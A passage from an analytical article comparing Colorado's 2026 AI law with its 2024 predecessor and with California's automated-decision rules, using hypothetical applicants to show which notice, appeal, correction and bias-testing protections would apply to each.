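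**Individuals get something they can use.** Owen's and Paula's cases show this. A person with a factual mistake in their file needs to know about it, correct it and have somebody look again, and the 2026 Act provides for all three. Paula would get little from a landlord's impact assessment. The Community Economic Defense Project, which helps Colorado tenants facing eviction, testified for the bill on May 5.

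The 2024 Act already gave people notice, reasons, correction and an appeal. The 2026 Act adds a deadline, access to the data, the product's name and a better definition of human review. These are improvements, but legislators could have added them without removing the risk duties.

**The new law adds little specifically for applicants to small firms.** The 2026 Act applies to organizations of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, while the 2024 Act had an exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees. But even with that exemption, Owen's firm already owed him a notice, an explanation, a chance to correct his data and an appeal. He gains the same improvements as everyone else, and he loses the express right to reasons and any chance of seeing the developer's impact assessment.

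**Discrimination remains illegal.** This matters most to Denise, who could challenge the gap penalty under state or federal employment law. The 2026 Act states that complying with it is no defense to a discrimination claim, so the employer can't win by proving it sent every letter on time. But her claim depends on group results she doesn't have.

Some supporters also present the 2026 Act as requiring more than it does. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), summarizing an analysis by the law firm Mintz, describes a framework that requires organizations to "assess potential harms", but the statute contains no such requirement. If companies assess harms anyway, they will do voluntarily some of what the 2024 Act would have required. Mintz also expects software vendors across the country to document their products more carefully, because their Colorado customers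 will ask for the information.

A notice-based law has costs too. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained in October that the Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost. The Colorado Attorney General's website had explained how to request a cost-benefit analysis of the August draft, but people had to do so within five days of the draft's publication in the Colorado Register.

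The supporters have the stronger argument about individual mistakes, and perhaps about what was politically possible in May 2026, but they have no good answer for Denise. Comparing selection rates once a year would have cost her prospective employer little, and the state could have required it while also giving Owen and Paula better rights.

### California uses both approaches

California's rules on automated decisions combine consumer rights with risk assessments.

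California's notices are more detailed than Colorado's, and businesses must generally also offer an opt-out or an appeal. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must tell people beforehand which categories of personal information affect the system's output, how it uses the output, and what role a human has. After a decision, people can ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. Colorado's law gives people a clearer right to correct their data. California's automated-decision rules don't mention correction, although the state's privacy law includes a general right to it.

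The same California regulations require a business to carry out a risk assessment before it starts using the technology for an important decision. For uses that began before 2026, the deadline is the end of 2027. The business must review each assessment at least every three years, update it after a material change, and send summary information to the state's privacy agency, which can demand the full document. This is a weaker check for bias than the one in Colorado's 2024 Act, because unlawful discrimination is only one of several harms that a business may consider, and it doesn't have to consider it.

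An exception for hiring probably does more to encourage testing. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that wants to use the exception has to know whether its tool discriminates. The Aurora employer, with a ratio of 0.60, could not safely rely on the exception without finding the cause of that ratio. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in discrimination cases.

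California's rules show that a state can require companies both to examine their systems and to give people notices and appeals, as Colorado's 2024 Act did. No one yet knows from experience how well this combination works.

### California's narrower trigger

However, the rules cover far fewer decisions than Colorado's because they exclude any decision in which a qualified human reviewer weighs the output and has the final word. PYMNTS reports that Mintz considers Colorado's "materially influence" test broader and warns that a human reviewer may not be enough to escape it. The article also describes the new test as broader than Colorado's old "substantial factor" test, which is hard to reconcile with the two definitions. The difference in coverage will be smaller if Colorado's final rules keep Standard 2.

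California's rules also apply only to businesses that its privacy law covers. That law covers businesses that have at least about $28 million in yearly revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. California's list of covered decisions doesn't include insurance or government benefits. The privacy law also exempts several kinds of data that other laws regulate, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) pointed out that Colorado's Act covers data sets that California's rules don't.

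If the four people lived in California, its rules would probably protect only one of them:

| Person | Do California's rules apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | Probably not | A 30-person accounting firm is unlikely to reach the thresholds |
| Denise | Yes | The tool chose whom to interview without human involvement |
| Paula | Mostly not | California's privacy law exempts most uses of consumer reports |
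| Walter | Probably not | The law exempts most patient data, and most hospitals are nonprofits, which it doesn't cover |

Denise is also the person who loses most from Colorado's repeal. In California, her employer would have to carry out a risk assessment and would have a reason to check for discrimination before relying on the hiring exception. It could still avoid both by having a qualified recruiter read every application, which might help Denise if the recruiter doesn't mark applicants down for gaps as the tool does.

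California's rules could help some applicants in Colorado too. A company that uses one hiring tool in both states may find a problem while preparing to comply with those rules, and it would have little reason to fix the tool only in California. If the Aurora employer hires only in Colorado, it doesn't have to check its tool against California's rules.
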